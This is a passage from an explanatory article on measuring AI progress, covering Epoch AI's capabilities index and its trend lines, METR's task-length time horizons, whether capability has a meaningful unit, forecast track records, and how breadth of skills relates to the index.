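On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5, which is also at 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 20 points lower, so its predicted score is 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. A model at 166 should score 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. With a slope of 0.4, the predictions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the model at 166 would be 0.03% and 99.8%. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models close to 150, but it stops being useful much sooner than the shallower one, which can track progress for years.

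Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It combines developers' figures with its own tests and independent leaderboards, so that a developer can't raise a model's rating just by publishing the model's best results. Developers can still train for popular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are. A model that does only one job very well may get a low rating.

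New results can shift all the values, because the values are estimated together. Gemini 3 Pro's rating, for example, was 154.0 in an early analysis and 153.1 by September 2026.

### Two speeds

The table shows some of the models that set a record on the index. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others come from Epoch AI.

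| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

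In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had been the best of their kind on release, starting with o1-mini, and another to those of 10 earlier or simpler models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others gained 6. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

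The data for those trend lines end with Claude Fable 5, which still held the record in mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5. GPT-6 Astra then scored almost exactly on the line. The line reaches about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. That range covers more than eight months of progress at the current rate, so one disappointing or impressive release is weak evidence about the trend.

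An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a smaller acceleration. It estimated that growth rose by about 90% in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. The two analyses give similar estimates of recent growth and differ mainly in their estimates for the slower period before it.

One reason is that the analyses start at different points. The earlier analysis included models released before 2023, so its slow period includes the big improvement that led up to GPT-4. The later one starts with GPT-4, after which the record barely moved for almost a year. The earlier analysis also used a line that bends at one date, which counts the jump when reasoning models arrived as part of the faster growth. Using separate lines leaves the jump out of both slopes. "About twice as fast" is a fair summary of either result, but a more exact ratio would depend on these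 choices.

### Which curve fits best

A straight line that bends once is one possible description of progress. Another is exponential growth, in which progress has been speeding up all along and will continue to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight descriptions, including one straight line, two separate lines, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

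A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted the curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They did this for the ECI, METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, an index of maths tests, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

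Two separate lines gave the best forecasts for three of the four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep accelerating forecast almost as well. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on these conditions in training. But only about a year of the results predate reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in pace.

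### Measuring capability in hours

METR measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in minutes.

The calculation resembles the one behind the ECI, with human time in place of difficulty:

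P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time a person needs and β is the slope. Suppose a model has a twelve-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7. A three-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the model should succeed 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) of the time, or 80%. On a 48-hour task it should succeed 20% of the time. For an employer who needs 80% reliability, this model's horizon is therefore effectively three hours.

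*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives METR's 50% time horizons as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later in February 2026. Figures this high are very uncertain because the models are near the top of the range METR's tasks can measure.

The slope can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model passes more tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon would have been about 25% lower. The extra successes would have made the curve steeper, so it would have crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

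Time horizons grow exponentially and the ECI grows linearly, but the two largely measure the same progress in different units. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth, each year. Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, and its time horizon is about two and a half times as long.

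In 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons in other fields. Models had horizons of around an hour or more in competitive programming, maths contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Those for self-driving cars doubled less than once a year. Many of the figures for how long tasks take humans were rough estimates, but a 40-fold gap is too large for that to explain. At four months per doubling, computer use would take nearly two years to reach the other fields' current horizons, so models would remain much weaker at it despite equal growth.

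METR reported a further acceleration in November 2026, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Linford (2026) covered the finding in a newsletter article, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

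Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail. The public index shows no comparable change up to September, when the best model still fit the earlier trend. Both findings could be right, since METR looked at later, internal data from one company, and a few months of releases is too little data to reveal a new trend. METR's finding also covers only tasks with clear instructions and a clear measure of success.

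### Whether capability has a unit

Saying that capability is growing "twice as fast" makes sense only if each one-point increase on the scale represents the same gain in capability. Temperature in degrees Celsius works this way, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. The essay on measuring AI progress argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like these.

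The ECI's logistic curve is an assumption that determines which improvements count as equal. On any one benchmark, going from 50% to 73% earns as many points as going from 73% to 88%. Other curves fit the scores equally well. In one comparison that the essay cites, the logistic curve explained 86% of the variation in scores, and a straight line cut off at the top and bottom explained 87%.

Hours are a natural unit for time horizons, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. The horizon grew by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.5's entire horizon was 293 minutes, so this one update would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress in the history of computing.

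The essay also suggests that the acceleration of 2024 may be partly an artefact of the tests. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills these models are best at. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. METR's task set also changes as the tasks get harder. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks come mostly from one collection and most of the rest from another, and progress appears to speed up near the point where models move from the first to the second. WeirdML, which didn't change in this way, shows no acceleration.

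This explanation is plausible but unproven, as the essay acknowledges. If the newer benchmarks really do distinguish better between models, and the statistical method accounts for this correctly, the acceleration is real. Running older models on newer tests and newer models on older tests would help show whether it is, although the newest models would get nearly full marks on many of the old tests.

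The objection matters much less for rankings. Any sensible curve would put GPT-5 above GPT-4, and replacing the index values with ranks would preserve nearly the same pattern (a correlation of about 0.97). The objection also matters less for measuring breadth, because counting the fields in which a model meets a set standard requires only a list of fields and a standard for each, not equal units of capability.

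Comparing forecasts with outcomes also avoids the problem, because a forecast can be about a particular test or sum of money. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

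Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult maths test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Both maths scores and revenue therefore grew faster than informed people expected. These results don't show how many kinds of work the progress covered, since rapid growth in demand for coding tools alone could raise revenue a lot.

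### How quickly breadth is growing

The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist largely of maths and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up.

The best models have different strengths, even in fields as close as maths and programming. Epoch AI also calculates separate ratings for some fields, on the same scale as its general index. A model with a maths rating of 170 does as well in maths as one would expect from a model with a general rating of 170. GPT-6 Astra has the record maths rating, 170, but its software engineering rating is only 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's leading 167. At 14 points a year, the gap between Astra's two ratings equals about five months of progress.

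Differences between people and models are much larger. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent both patterns, so in August 2026 another group of researchers extended the ECI to four skills and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weight for each skill, so a model can make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another.

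| Skill | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge | Unclear, as no leading model has taken the main tests |

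Models clearly reach the level of an expert in the field in only one of the four skills. The researchers project that models will reach expert level on the puzzles by spring 2027 and overtake committees of experts at agentic work by mid-2027.

The science result partly reflects how much models can remember. On one set of chemistry questions, people with chemistry PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but few chemists would claim to have memorized their whole field.

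All these results are tentative. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker have a score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second assumption builds some upward trend into the results wherever scores are scarce. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average adults on the puzzles but close to overtaking every human group at agentic work.

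An index can rise steadily while breadth grows at almost any rate. Suppose the best model's rating goes from 152 to 166 and then to 180 over two years, and that 70% on a field's test counts as competent. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a model reaches 70% when its rating is about 8.5 points above the test's difficulty, so the difficulty of a field's test determines the rating at which models become competent in that field. The table shows how many of ten fields the best model would be competent in for four invented cases.

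| Ratings at which models become competent | At 152 | At 166 | At 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 points from 145 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two below 152, eight between 168 and 178 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Two below 152, six between 154 and 164, one at 175, one at 230 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Two below 152, eight above 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The rating rises by 14 points a year in all four cases, but breadth grows steadily in the first, suddenly in the second, quickly and then slowly in the third, and not at all in the fourth. To tell which case is closest to the truth, researchers would need to know how hard the remaining fields are, including the many without a good benchmark.

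The example also assumes that one ability determines performance in every field. If developers improve mainly maths and code, and most new benchmarks test maths and code, the index can rise while models get no better at reading floor plans or interviewing clients.

Some evidence suggests that breadth has grown along with the index. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the number of abilities scoring at least 7 out of 10 in *A Definition of AGI* rose from one to four, though two models are too few to establish a rate.

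A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the institute's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.
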